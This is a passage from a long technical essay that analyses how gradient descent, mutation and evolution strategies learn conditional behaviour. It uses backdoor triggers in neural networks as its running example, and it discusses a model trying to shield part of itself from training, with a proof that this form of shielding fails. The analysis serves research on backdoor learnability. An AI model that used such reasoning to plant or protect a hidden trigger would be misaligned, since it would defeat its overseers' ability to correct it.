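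They concluded that three parts interact: the first-layer part, the matching and the copying. This also explained why some data sets delay the drop. More classes of item slowed only the matching, while more labels slowed only the copying. These were small networks on one task, but the evidence comes from intervening on the parts during training, which is much stronger than a loss curve that happens to have the right shape.

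### A cost for each part makes a real valley

So far, the loss has not penalized an unfinished part. Adding a penalty of 0.05(|u| + |v|) to the two-weight loss changes this by pulling each weight toward zero with a constant force of 0.05. While the weights are small, the upward pull on u is about v, and the upward pull on v is about u. If both weights start at 0.01, each is pulled up by about 0.01 and down by 0.05, so both shrink and reach zero at a time of about 0.22.

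If both weights start just above 0.05 (about 0.0501 if they are equal), they grow until each is about 0.97. The finished behavior has a total loss of about 0.10, compared with 0.50 when both weights are zero. Between zero and the finished behavior is a valley in the sense used for genomes, but a very shallow one. At its worst point the loss is 0.5025, only half a percent above the loss at zero, and once both weights pass about 0.1 the loss is lower than at zero. Even so, gradient descent starting from 0.01 never crosses the valley.

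This settles one point in the LessWrong exchange. Gradient descent does change both weights at once here, but it moves both in the wrong direction. Changing many weights together doesn't carry it across a valley, because the slope each weight follows depends on the current, unfinished values of the others. A blind jump does better, since a random change from zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each weight lowers the total loss about 9% of the time. But a real network has many other weights, and changing all of them by that much could do a lot of damage elsewhere.

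A rare trigger makes the valley worse because it weakens the upward pull without reducing the penalty. When one example in eight contains the trigger, the upward pull on equal weights never exceeds 0.048. This is less than the penalty of 0.05, so even a finished backdoor would decay.

Whether there is a valley depends on the form of the penalty. When the penalty is on |u| + |v|, a behavior of strength s adds a penalty of at least 0.1√s. The square root rises very steeply near zero, while the benefit of a weak behavior is only about s, so a weak enough behavior always adds more penalty than benefit. The usual penalty in practice is weight decay, which applies to the squares of the weights. Two weights can then produce strength s with a penalty proportional to s. If the benefit per unit of strength exceeds the penalty per unit, it does so from the start, and there is no valley.

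With three weights, the valley comes back even under weight decay, because the smallest penalty for a product s is now proportional to s^(2/3). With a penalty of 0.025(u² + v² + x²) on the product of three equal weights, the threshold is again about 0.05. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) proved the general version for linear networks with a single output in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*. With one hidden layer, the all-zero network is either a saddle or the best solution, depending on whether the signal in the data outweighs the weight decay. With two or more hidden layers, so that at least three weights multiply, it is a local minimum however strong the signal is.

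Ziyin and colleagues argue that when the signal is weak, this trap can be wide enough to catch networks that start from common initial settings. They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, with increasing weight decay, and its performance eventually fell to that of a trivial model. A linear regression's performance never fell that far. The theory predicts this difference, but the result doesn't prove that the trap caused ResNet-18's collapse.

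*Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) in effect tests the multiplication itself. It replaces each weight in ordinary image networks with a product of two or more factors and trains the factors, to get networks in which most weights are zero. The new network can represent the same functions as the old one, so any difference comes from how training searches. Standard starting values worked in a few cases with two factors and consistently failed with more. Some products began with factors so small that they never moved during training.

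In a ResNet-18 with ten factors per weight, these dead weights reduced accuracy even with no weight decay. There was no penalty and so no valley, which makes this look like the extreme slowness in the lower rows of the table. Kolb and colleagues fixed it by drawing the starting factors from a range that excludes values near zero, which makes sense if the parts were reachable but started too close to the saddle.

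### What a wide network adds

A wide network contains many candidate pairs, and some of them may start on the far side of the valley. A pair succeeds if its two weights sum to more than about 0.1 or less than about -0.1. The weights don't both have to be beyond 0.05, because a large weight can pull up a small one, so a pair at 0.08 and 0.03 succeeds. If the starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02, roughly 40 pairs in 100,000 meet this condition. About 8 of those have both weights beyond 0.05 with matching signs.

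A network with 1,000 such pairs has about a one-in-three chance of containing a winning pair. With 10,000 pairs the chance is 98%, and with 100,000 it is practically certain. Gradient descent then builds the behavior from that pair, while almost all the others shrink to zero.

Random initialization supplied the coordinated change here and descent only amplified it, so descent did not cross the valley. A wider network therefore has more chances of a lucky combination, much as a larger population does under mutation. But the network's chances all come before training, and one network holds all of them, so the gradient strengthens every lucky pair at once.

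The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, that each gate could detect this trigger alone, and that training takes small steps without noise. Noise from random batches could push a pair over the threshold or back under it. The pairs also share the same output, so once one has grown, the remaining error is smaller and the slope for the others is weaker. This penalty is also lower for one strong pair than for several weak ones of the same total strength, so the leading pair tends to displace the others.

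Such lucky starting weights quickly become rarer as the number of parts grows. If three weights must each start with a magnitude above 0.05, and their signs must give a positive product, about one set in a million qualifies. With four weights, about one set in 84 million does.

The size of the starting weights matters even more than the number of pairs. If their standard deviation is 0.01, only about one pair in 650 billion starts past the threshold. This is a problem for the width argument, because common methods start wider networks with smaller weights. Ziyin and colleagues put the usual scale at roughly one over the square root of the width. Under that rule, a layer of 2,500 units starts with a standard deviation of 0.02 and has roughly a 60% chance of containing a pair past the threshold. A layer of 10,000 units starts at 0.01, and its chance is about one in 65 million. In this model,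 making the network wider helps only if the starting weights don't shrink as the width grows.

The experiments on width are more encouraging. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) carried out about 200,000 training runs on a task in which the label depends on a combination of a few inputs and no single input helps predict it. They varied the width from 10 to 100,000 units and the training set from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and took fewer steps. This held with both conventional starting weights and a sparse scheme in which each unit starts out connected to only a few inputs.

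The sparse scheme shows the role of luck. Suppose 4 of 50 inputs matter, and each hidden unit starts out connected to 10 inputs chosen at random. About one unit in 1,100 will be connected to all four. Such a unit has far fewer irrelevant inputs to rule out, so it needs far fewer examples to find the right ones. Edelman and colleagues call these units lottery tickets and describe width as a parallel search for them.

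The lucky units in these experiments learn from less data, which is a different advantage from starting beyond a valley. The experiments therefore support the general idea that a wider network supplies more lucky starts, but they don't test the threshold itself. The paper also proves that training with noisy gradients can succeed through a large network, many steps, a lot of data or a lot of luck, but some mixture of these has to grow with the number of possible input combinations. For 4 inputs out of 50, there are 230,300 combinations. A wider network can meet this requirement with more units instead of more steps.

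Small networks can already hold enough tickets for an easy task. In the toy networks of *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026), sparse subnetworks became more accurate as the hidden layer widened, and were close to their maximum accuracy by 128 to 256 units. Spare capacity had a milder effect in the induction-head experiments, where it mainly sped up learning. With only one of the eight second-layer heads active throughout training, the network still learned the task almost perfectly, whichever head it was, but it left the plateau somewhat later.

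### Two modules that have to agree

In Leo Gao's example, gradient descent changes two identical modules together, while random mutations make them differ. This looks like the best case for the view that gradient descent handles coordinated changes. Mutation becomes less likely to keep the modules matched as they get bigger. If each module has ten settings, and each pair of changes has a one in ten chance of matching closely enough, all ten pairs match once in 10 billion tries on average.

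Gao considered a model that tries to protect part of itself from training, and a short proof shows that this form of protection can't work. Let C(x, y) be the combined output when the modules produce x and y. To protect the modules, the slopes of C with respect to x and y must both be zero wherever x = y. When the modules change together, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of those slopes, which is also zero. C(x, x) is therefore the same for every x, so the modules' shared value has no effect on the output. If their shared value does affect the output, any smooth check must leave a nonzero slope that gradient descent can follow.

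But Gao's modules already work at the start, unlike a gate and a payload link that both start at zero. In the penalized two-weight model, both weights can also change together, but near zero this increases the loss.

The discussion under Gao's post included a harder case. Suppose a model classifies animals using two computations, one that counts legs and one that estimates size. Each contains a hidden piece that wrecks its result under the same rare condition. Repairing only one computation barely changes the loss, so the slope of the loss is nearly zero in the direction of each repair. One reply was that in a differentiable function, two changes that have no effect separately can't have an effect together.

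That is true only to first order, and the two-weight model is a counterexample. If the right answer needs both repairs, its strength is p·q, where p and q measure how far each repair has gone. At p = q = 0, the loss has zero slope in both p and q, even though making both repairs would lower it. Gradient descent is stuck there, as the objector thought, but the point is a saddle. If either repair has gone even 1% of the way, the loss has a slope in the other. Sabotage like this would therefore last only if it held both repairs at exactly zero, unless a penalty on the repairs turned the saddle into a local minimum.

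Hard thresholds protect it more. A ReLU unit whose input is well below zero outputs exactly zero, and small changes to its incoming weights don't change that. If the repair has to pass through such a unit and the unit stays off on every training example, the slope is zero across a whole region, so starting at 0.01 is no better than starting at zero. The same is true of a gate that gives no response until it is nearly right.

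## Which triggers give the search a direction

The two-weight model treated the trigger as one signal, which the gate detected more or less strongly, but most triggers are combinations of features. "Quartz ledger:" consists of two words in a fixed order, and Khilar's decoys trained the model not to respond to only part of the wording. A search that starts without a detector for the whole combination has to find the features that matter, usually among many that don't. It can do this gradually only if a gate that checks for some of the right features scores better than no gate.

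Correlation is one way to measure whether a trigger gives the search a direction. Let a feature be +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent, and let the target be 1 when training rewards the payload and 0 otherwise. Theorists in this area define the correlation between them as the average of their product over all examples. A feature with zero correlation provides no evidence, on its own, that it is related to the trigger.

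### When every feature must be present

If a trigger requires k features at once, each present in half of the examples and independent of the others, then all k are present in a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the examples. In those examples, each feature and the target equal 1. In all the others, the target is 0 because the payload is wrong there. Each feature's correlation with the target is therefore 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.125 for three features, about 0.001 for ten and about one in a million for twenty. An irrelevant feature has a correlation of zero.

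A correlation of 0.001 can be enough to identify a trigger's features. An irrelevant feature has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of appearing in all of 15 triggered examples. With 1,000 candidate features, 15 triggered examples therefore rule out every irrelevant one about 97% of the time. For a ten-feature trigger, a training set needs about 15,000 examples in total to include 15 triggered ones.

A partial gate also reduces the loss, as long as the payload can be weak. If the gate checks j of the trigger's k features, the payload strength that minimizes squared loss is 2^−(k−j), the chance that the unchecked features are also present. A payload of that strength removes the same fraction of the loss. For a four-feature trigger, an ungated payload removes 1/16 of the loss, and gates that check one, two, three and four features remove 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and all of it. Each correct feature doubles the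 gain, so the search has a direction from the start.

If the payload can only be fully on or fully off, the same landscape has a valley. A gate that checks two of the four features fires on a quarter of the examples and is wrong on three quarters of those, which is worse than having no payload. A gate that checks three is right half the time it fires and breaks even, so only the complete gate is an improvement.

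Mutation can also follow the gradual route, but the first steps reduce the loss very little. Checking the first feature lowers the average loss by 1/512 for a four-feature gate and by about one part in two million for a ten-feature gate. Selection outweighs drift only when an advantage is larger than roughly one over the population size. If fitness rose by the same amount as the loss fell, a population of 100 would be too small for selection to favor the first feature of the four-feature gate, and the ten-feature gate would need a population in the millions.

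### When the parts are invisible on their own

Now suppose the trigger counts as present when an odd number of the k features are present, a rule called *parity*. Knowing all but one of the features still gives only even odds of guessing the target, because the last feature can always reverse the answer. No single feature correlates with the target, and no group of fewer than k features does either.

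*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) uses parities to test how networks solve problems of this kind. If the target is written as +1 or −1, the parity of a guessed set of features has a correlation with the target of magnitude 1 if the set is exactly right and 0 if it isn't. With three relevant features out of 50, there are 19,600 possible sets. A gate built on two correct features and one wrong one scores the same as a gate built on three wrong ones, so the scores give a search that tests whole sets this way no direction until it finds the right set.

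Nobody is likely to choose a parity of ten words as a backdoor. But a parity of two turns up whenever one cue reverses the correct response to another, and a lot of conditional behavior has that form. Let p be a cue that is +1 or −1 equally often, and let t be the trigger, +1 when present and −1 when absent. The correct response is

y = t·p,

so the system should copy p when the trigger is present and do the opposite when it is absent.

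If the trigger appears half the time, independently of p, neither part is useful alone. Copying p is right half the time, and so is doing the opposite. Knowing only whether the trigger is present doesn't help either.

If the trigger appears in 10% of cases, the correlation between y and p is the average of t, which is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Always outputting −p is now right 90% of the time, and both processes can find this response without detecting the trigger. Under squared loss, the best unconditional output is −0.8p. This leaves an error of magnitude 0.2 on ordinary examples and 1.8 on triggered ones, so the triggered 10% of examples account for 90% of the remaining squared error.

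After the network has learned the unconditional response, the exception is one step away. While a hidden unit does not respond to p, the weight connecting the trigger to that unit has zero slope, because the error it could correct is positive as often as it is negative. Once the unit responds to p, it is usually more sensitive at one value of p than at the other, so the contributions from the two values no longer cancel and the slope is no longer zero. Similarly, a lineage that already has the unconditional response needs mutation to add only the gate.

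A rarer trigger makes the unconditional response easier to find but leaves a weaker signal for finding the exception. When the trigger appears 1% of the time, the unconditional response has a correlation of −0.98, but only 4% of the original squared error is left to guide the search to the exception, compared with 36% when the trigger appears 10% of the time.

### Staircases and leaps

Theorists have worked out how much such intermediate steps help a network that starts from random weights. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets that depend on the same three features out of d. All the features are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with even odds. The targets are

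z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

The first target is a parity. The second adds terms to the same parity for the first feature alone and for the first two together. A two-layer network can provably learn the second target from a number of examples proportional to d, but in the same training regime it provably can't learn the first from that few.

The general condition is that the products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature. This condition is necessary for learning that efficiently and nearly sufficient, though some unusually symmetric targets meet it and still fail. The products don't have to be nested. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ qualifies because the network can learn all four features one at a time before learning their product. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ doesn't qualify because z₃z₄ adds two new features at once.

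A year later, the same three researchers extended this to bigger jumps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the *leap* of a target as the largest number of new features that any product adds, using the order that keeps this number as small as possible. They conjecture that an ordinary fully connected network, trained on one fresh example per step, needs about

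d^max(Leap − 1, 1)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Each step takes about d operations for a network of fixed size, so the total time is about d^max(Leap, 2).

Here is what the formula gives for six relevant features out of 100, with all constants left out.

| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all six | 6 | 10 billion |
| The same, plus the parity of the first three | 3 | 10,000 |
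| The same, plus every step from one feature to six | 1 | 100 |

One intermediate reward shortens the search by a factor of a million. Lenski and colleagues found something similar in Avida, where the logic operation EQU evolved only when simpler operations were also rewarded. In both cases, the reward has to come from the environment or the training data, not from the search itself.

The exponent follows from the earlier results on products of small weights. In a network with d inputs, the starting weights are about 1/√d in size. When k is at least three, a product of k such weights takes a time of about d^((k−2)/2) to grow. A single example gives a very noisy estimate of the slope, so the step size has to be small, about d^(−k/2) in the proof. Dividing the time by the step size gives d^(k−1) steps. With two weights, the time grows only with the logarithm of d, so a leap of two is hardly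 slower than a leap of one.

So the evenly balanced version of y = t·p is not much of an obstacle to gradient descent. Neither part correlates with the answer, but the leap is only two. Triggers that require every feature do even better, because the formula for "all present" contains every smaller combination. For two features it is

¼(1 + z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂),

and in general the leap is one however many features the trigger has. The constants that the conjecture leaves out do get worse as k grows, because every term has a coefficient of only 2⁻ᵏ.

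When the trigger appears in 10% of cases, y = t·p is also a staircase, because it equals −0.8p + 0.6τp, where τ is the trigger rescaled to mean zero and variance one. The theorems assume balanced features, so they don't strictly cover this case, but the order of learning is the same.

Abbe and colleagues prove the conjecture only for certain targets whose inputs follow a bell curve, and only with a modified training procedure that trains one layer at a time and limits the size of the weights. Their experiment used ordinary training on inputs of +1 and −1. The network had 300 hidden units and 100 input features, and its target was made of four products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 features, each including all the features in the one before. The test error fell in stages separated by long plateaus as the network learned the products in that order.

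This count includes only features that the network has to learn, but a pretrained language model may already have a single internal signal for a whole phrase.

### Progress that the loss doesn't show

Networks can learn small parities even though a pure parity has no staircase. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 features out of d = 10, 20 or 30. They varied the starting weights, the loss function and the number of examples per step, from 1 to 1,024. For 15 network designs, every combination of these settings had at least one step size at which 5 or more of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as d^O(k), meaning d raised to a fixed multiple of k. In most designs, the error stayed at the level of guessing for most of the run and then dropped suddenly.

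Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start, so the search is not blind, although it looks like a blind search that finally hits the answer. A blind search that tests one random set per step is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any other. With 19,600 possible sets, about 50 runs in a million would succeed immediately.

Other results also give reasons to reject blind search. A search over all subsets of 30 features would have about a billion to try, and nothing in the starting weights favors small sets, yet the networks finished much faster when fewer features mattered. Networks with the same starting weights had similar learning curves even when trained on different random examples, while different starting weights gave very different curves. A blind search would depend on the luck of each draw. With still more features, the number of steps began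 to grow faster than the original power law, which wouldn't happen if the network were trying sets at random.

The outcome depends on the network's nonlinearity rather than on a feature of the target. No single input correlates with a parity, but a hidden unit sums its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, which makes its output depend slightly on many combinations of inputs at once. Barak and colleagues calculate the effect for a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. The slope for each relevant weight is the unit's correlation with the other k − 1 relevant features. The slope for an irrelevant weight is the unit's correlation with all k relevant features plus the irrelevant one, which is weaker because the combination is larger. They call the difference a *Fourier gap*.

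With 51 features, four of them relevant, the formula gives slopes of about 0.00115 for the relevant weights and 0.00007 for the rest. A single example's contribution to the slope varies by about 0.7, so it takes several hundred thousand examples for the gap between the two slopes to match the noise, and several million to identify the four relevant features reliably. This is slow, but the slope points in a useful direction from the first step, and the gap tends to widen as the relevant weights grow.

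So the unit starts with a faint version of the gate. Because the starting network contains traces of many gates, including the right one, a search over the weights has a slight slope to follow where a search over whole sets would face a plateau. Mutation could in principle use the same trace if it made small changes to these weights and measured fitness very precisely.

The researchers could see this progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. The largest movement grew steadily while the loss looked flat, but it didn't do so when they trained the network on noise. They also prove that a simplified network, which multiplies k weighted sums, spends nearly all of its training time with an error above 49% when there are three or more features. They saw grokking when they trained on a limited set of examples with weight decay. At least on this task, then, a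 sudden jump doesn't mean the parts were missing until the jump.

With three relevant features out of 40, wider networks learned in fewer steps, but the number of steps leveled off at large widths. A blind search would keep getting faster as it ran more attempts in parallel. Network width is therefore only partly comparable to population size, because each extra starting point still needs time to grow.

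The proofs cover fewer cases than the experiments. The main theorem for standard networks requires particular starting weights and a batch size of about dᵏ, which is large enough to reveal the relevant features in one step. In the experiments, networks trained on batches of a single example also succeeded, and Barak and colleagues leave the general explanation as an open question.

Parities remain hard to learn even with gradients. Testing every set of k features out of d takes about dᵏ/k! tries, and gradient descent is conjectured to take about dᵏ time in total. It does much better than a search run without knowing how many features matter, but little or no better than a search limited to sets of k features.

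### Learning from averages

Computer scientists compare search processes by the information they get from the data. In a *statistical query*, the learner chooses a function of an example and its correct answer, and receives the average of that function over all examples, accurate to within a stated tolerance. It never sees an individual example. In a *correlational statistical query*, the learner can ask only how strongly a function of the input correlates with the correct answer. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys what each kind of learner can do.

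Leslie Valiant's theory of *evolvability* describes evolution in similar terms. In *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (Kanade, Valiant and Wortman Vaughan, 2010), an organism is a function from circumstances to responses, and an ideal function gives the best response in each circumstance. An organism's performance is the correlation between its function and the ideal one, estimated from a limited number of experiences. In each generation, a mutation procedure produces a limited number of variants. If any of them beat the current organism by more than a set tolerance, one of those survives. Otherwise, the survivor is one that performs about as well as the current organism. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if this process can get close to any function in the class, from any starting point, with resources that grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the accuracy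 required.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class is evolvable in this sense exactly when a learner can learn it efficiently from correlational queries. Any evolvable class can be learned this way because every measurement of performance is a correlational query. To prove the converse, Feldman designed mutation procedures that carry out the steps of any given query learner. The theorem therefore allows any mutation procedure that a computer can run efficiently, even one that doesn't resemble copying errors in DNA.

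Gradient descent asks very similar questions. With a squared loss of ½(f − y)², where f is the network's output, the slope for a weight w is the average of

f·∂f/∂w − y·∂f/∂w.

The first term doesn't involve the correct answer y. The second is the correlation between y and a function of the input, so computing each slope takes one correlational query, as *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) points out. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) derives the same form for a two-layer network and uses it to prove limits on what a network trained this way can learn.

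This makes gradient descent and mutation look more alike than the LessWrong exchange suggested. In practice, they differ in how much information each step provides. One gradient step on Khilar's model computes about 360 million slopes from one batch, while mutation has to test variants one at a time or in a large population. This difference doesn't affect the theorem, which only distinguishes polynomial growth from faster growth.

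General statistical queries are more powerful than correlational ones only in some settings. Reyzin explains that when the answers are yes or no and the learner knows how the inputs are distributed, any statistical query splits into correlational queries and queries that don't involve the answer, so both kinds of learner can learn the same things. But when one method has to work for every distribution of inputs, statistical queries can learn *halfspaces* and correlational queries can't. A halfspace outputs yes when a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold.

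Evolution can close even that gap if responses come in degrees. With graded responses and a squared penalty for error, evolution can learn exactly what statistical queries can (Feldman, 2010, *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*). The paper also shows that, for any fixed distribution of inputs, a mutation procedure can do this without performance ever dropping below its starting level. For triggers that require every feature, Feldman gives a simple procedure that works for any distribution and slightly adjusts each feature's contribution. This is the gradual route from the four-feature example, and it also depends on allowing weak responses.

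Recombination reduces the number of generations evolution needs, but it doesn't make new classes evolvable. As Reyzin recounts, Varun Kanade showed that evolution with two parents corresponds to making many correlational queries in parallel.

A learner using either kind of query can't efficiently learn parities when any subset of the d features may be relevant. There are 2^d such parities, all uncorrelated, so each answer rules out very few of them. If the number of relevant features, k, is fixed at three, for example, the number of possible parities grows only as d³, and a query learner can check them all. By Feldman's theorem, these parities are also evolvable, though perhaps only with a specially designed mutation procedure.

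A learner that sees individual examples can find even the large parities quickly, if the examples contain no errors. Each example gives one equation about which features matter, and standard algebra solves the equations. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that gradient descent can do this too under some conditions. If the numerical precision of the slopes multiplied by the batch size is below 1/8, it can simulate any efficient method that learns from examples. It can simulate a statistical-query learner at any batch size.

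Precision determines whether a single example detectably changes the average. In a batch of 1,000, the average of a yes-or-no quantity is a whole number of thousandths, so slopes accurate to about 13 binary digits are enough to recover the exact count. The procedure can count the examples that begin in a certain way, narrow the description until only one example fits, and read out that example in full. If the slopes are coarse and the batch is very large, individual examples can't be recovered from the average, and gradient descent can do no more than statistical queries can.

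These simulations use specially designed networks. The network's structure and starting weights contain the algorithm, the slopes act as its input, and the hidden units have an unusual response curve with five straight pieces. The proofs show that gradient descent as an update rule doesn't rule out learning a parity of any size, but they leave open whether an ordinary network, started from random weights, would ever behave like this.

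Known results suggest that ordinary networks stay closer to the correlational limit. For +1 and −1 features and a leap of at least two, the conjectured training time of d^max(Leap, 2) matches a lower bound that Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved for correlational queries. But that bound applies to learners that receive noisy averages, whereas their networks learn from one exact example at a time. The researchers call the match intriguing and don't have a full explanation for it.

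A standard design can get past the limit in at least one way, which is to train on the same example twice. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) shows that, with a large enough step size, the first gradient step leaves a trace of the example's correct answer in the weights, so the second step can depend on a transformed version of that answer instead of the answer itself. This can reveal structure that plain correlations miss when the answers are real numbers. For a trigger with a yes-or-no answer, it adds nothing to the averages, because any transformation of a quantity with only two values is the same quantity shifted and rescaled.

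## What random changes to network weights can find

Gradient descent and mutation get similar information from their data, and when mutations are small enough, the two also move a network in the same way. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for about the simplest kind of evolution, a single network with no population. Each trial adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every weight. If the loss falls, the network keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔL, the network keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔL), so a large β means strict selection. For very small σ, a trial moves the weights by an average of

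−(βσ²/2) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient. That is one step of gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus noise from the randomness of the trials.

Perfectly strict selection, which rejects every change that raises the loss, leads to a slightly different rule. If the random changes are small enough, half of them lower the loss. Those changes move about 0.8σ in the downhill direction on average, and selection rejects the other half, so the average progress per trial is about 0.4σ however steep the slope is.

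The proof holds for any architecture, and Whitelam and colleagues saw the same match in simulations with small but finite mutations. The proof doesn't cover populations whose members exchange information, or mutations that change the network's structure.

Mutation can match gradient descent on average even when no individual run does. In the two-weight model of a gate and a payload link, gradient descent stays stuck if both weights start at exactly zero. Mutation escapes, and it can build the behavior equally well with both weights positive or both negative. Half the runs go each way, so each weight's average over runs stays at zero, as the gradient descent equation predicts, even after every run has learned the behavior.

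The noise also helps the search cross a valley. In the version of that model with a penalty on each weight, the loss has to rise by 0.0025 on the way from zero to the finished behavior. At β = 400, the search keeps a change that raises the loss by that much 37% of the time, so it can get across. Strict selection with tiny changes gets stuck, as gradient descent does.

### The cost of finding the slope

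In this limit, random mutation with selection differs from gradient descent mainly in how much computation it needs. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random change of size σ per weight has a total length of about 84,000σ, nearly all of it perpendicular to the downhill direction. With a constant slope and perfectly strict selection, the downhill progress would overtake the accumulated sideways drift only after about 22 billion trials. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, gets all 7 billion slopes with roughly as much computation as a few runs of the model.

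Evolution strategies make better use of their trials because the bad ones count too. Each iteration makes N copies of the model, adds random noise σε to the weights of each, and scores them. It then standardizes the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives each copy a value Z. The model moves by

(α/N) · (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N),

where α is the step size. Copies that scored above average pull the model toward them, and copies that scored below average push it away.

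Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split this update into a part along the gradient and a sideways part. On a tilted plane, the part along the gradient has an expected length of α, whatever the number of copies. The sideways parts of different copies are unrelated and partly cancel, which leaves a length of about α√(d/N) for a model with d weights. The cosine of the angle between the update and the true gradient is therefore about

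√(N/(N + d)),

where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. With 30 copies and 7 billion weights, the cosine is 0.00007, and the model moves about 15,000 units sideways for every useful unit. A cosine of 0.5 would take 2.3 billion copies.

Yet Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) found in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that 30 copies are enough to fine-tune a large language model. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more on models with at most a few million weights. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%, while PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use gradients, reached 20.1% and 32.5%. Evolution strategies did best on all seven models tested, even though the researchers used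 the same evolution settings for every model and tuned the rival methods separately for each.

This comparison was with reinforcement learning, whose gradients are also noisy estimates because it samples answers and makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. It did not test gradient descent on known targets, as in Khilar's backdoor training, where every example supplied the target answer. If the probability of a target answer rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the usual training loss on that example falls by 4.6, even though the model's most likely answer stays the same. Qiu and colleagues scored only the most likely answer, so a payload with such a low probability would have earned nothing. Evolution strategies could use the finer loss too, so this limitation comes from the score rather than the search method.

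Selection without the averaging step has worked less well. In one attempt cited by Qiu and colleagues, a genetic algorithm fine-tuned about 9.5 million transformer weights and did worse than Adam, a standard gradient method.

### Why thirty copies can be enough

Sideways movement is a problem only if it does damage. Under the approximation that Dailey and colleagues use, and leaving out errors in measuring the scores, one update improves the score by about

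α·|g| − α²·C/(2N),

where |g| is the steepness of the slope and C is the landscape's total downward curvature, summed over all directions. The number of weights matters only through C.

Suppose the slope is 1, the step size is 0.01, and 100 directions have a curvature of 1 while the billions of other directions are flat. With 30 copies, the useful part of the update improves the objective by 0.01 and the sideways part worsens it by about 0.0002. If all 7 billion directions had a curvature of 1, the sideways part would worsen it by nearly 12,000.

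Extra copies reduce only the second term, so they stop helping once that term is small. Dailey and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles. The average improvement per update leveled off at around 30 copies, although the update kept getting shorter with more copies.

The sideways drift still accumulates. Dailey and colleagues cite a finding by Hoy and colleagues that its total length matches that of a random walk to within a few percent. With Dailey and colleagues' settings, each weight would drift about 0.002 from its starting value over 500 updates. The reward helps preserve only the behavior it measures, so the drift could in principle damage skills that the training problems never exercise, or wear away a dormant backdoor.

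### Progress when every copy is worse

Ordinary mutation and selection needs at least one mutated copy to beat its parent. Dailey and colleagues found that with evolution strategies, the parent could keep improving even though every mutated copy scored worse than it for most of a training run. They saw this in two language models with 7 billion weights and in a 60,000-weight image classifier that started from random weights.

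Random changes to very many weights all have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers their scores by about the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss, and the remaining differences still show which directions are better. With 100 equally curved directions and the best perturbation size, the formulas place the average copy up to five standard deviations below the parent. The best of 30 copies is usually only about two standard deviations above the average, so all 30 score below the parent.

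Smaller perturbations produced more copies that beat the parent, but training made much less progress. Tiny weight changes flip individual answers almost at random, so accuracy is jagged at small scales. Larger perturbations change accuracy enough to stand out from this jaggedness.

Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the model a short distance toward the best of 30 copies. This improved the model even when that copy was worse than its parent, though less than averaging all 30 did. A rule that adopts a copy only if it beats its parent would have rejected that copy and left the model unchanged. Natural selection is closer to that rule, since a living population consists of the mutants themselves and can't take a small step in a mutant's direction.

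### What larger perturbations can detect

Evolution strategies follow the slope of the average score across all their perturbations, which can differ from the slope at the model's current weights. This can let them cross a region of low scores that gradient descent can't get past.

In the penalized two-weight model, gradient descent fails when the weights start at 0.01 because the penalty pulls them down by 0.05, while the upward pull is only about 0.01. If both weights are randomly perturbed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a weight centered on 0.01 lands below zero 46% of the time, and there the penalty pulls it up. This reduces the penalty's average downward pull to 0.004. The upward pull is still about 0.01, so both weights grow until the behavior is nearly complete. With a standard deviation below about 0.04, the weights still shrink.

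Larger perturbations also help on some plateaus. Suppose a gate is a ReLU unit with 4,096 inputs, each of size 1. Its total input is −0.5 whenever the trigger is present, so it stays off and gradient descent has no slope to follow. If a mutation randomly changes each weight by 0.005, the changes add up across the inputs, and about 6% of such mutations switch the unit on. Whether this improves the score depends on which other examples also switch it on.

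A real search is harder because it also perturbs every other weight. Dailey and colleagues used perturbations of only 0.001 per weight, which would almost never switch on the unit in this example and would blur only very narrow valleys.

### Rewarding agreement between two contexts

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim for evolution strategies in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, arguing that backpropagation can't link a model's behavior in two separate contexts. If true, this would be important because conditional behavior means behaving differently in different contexts.

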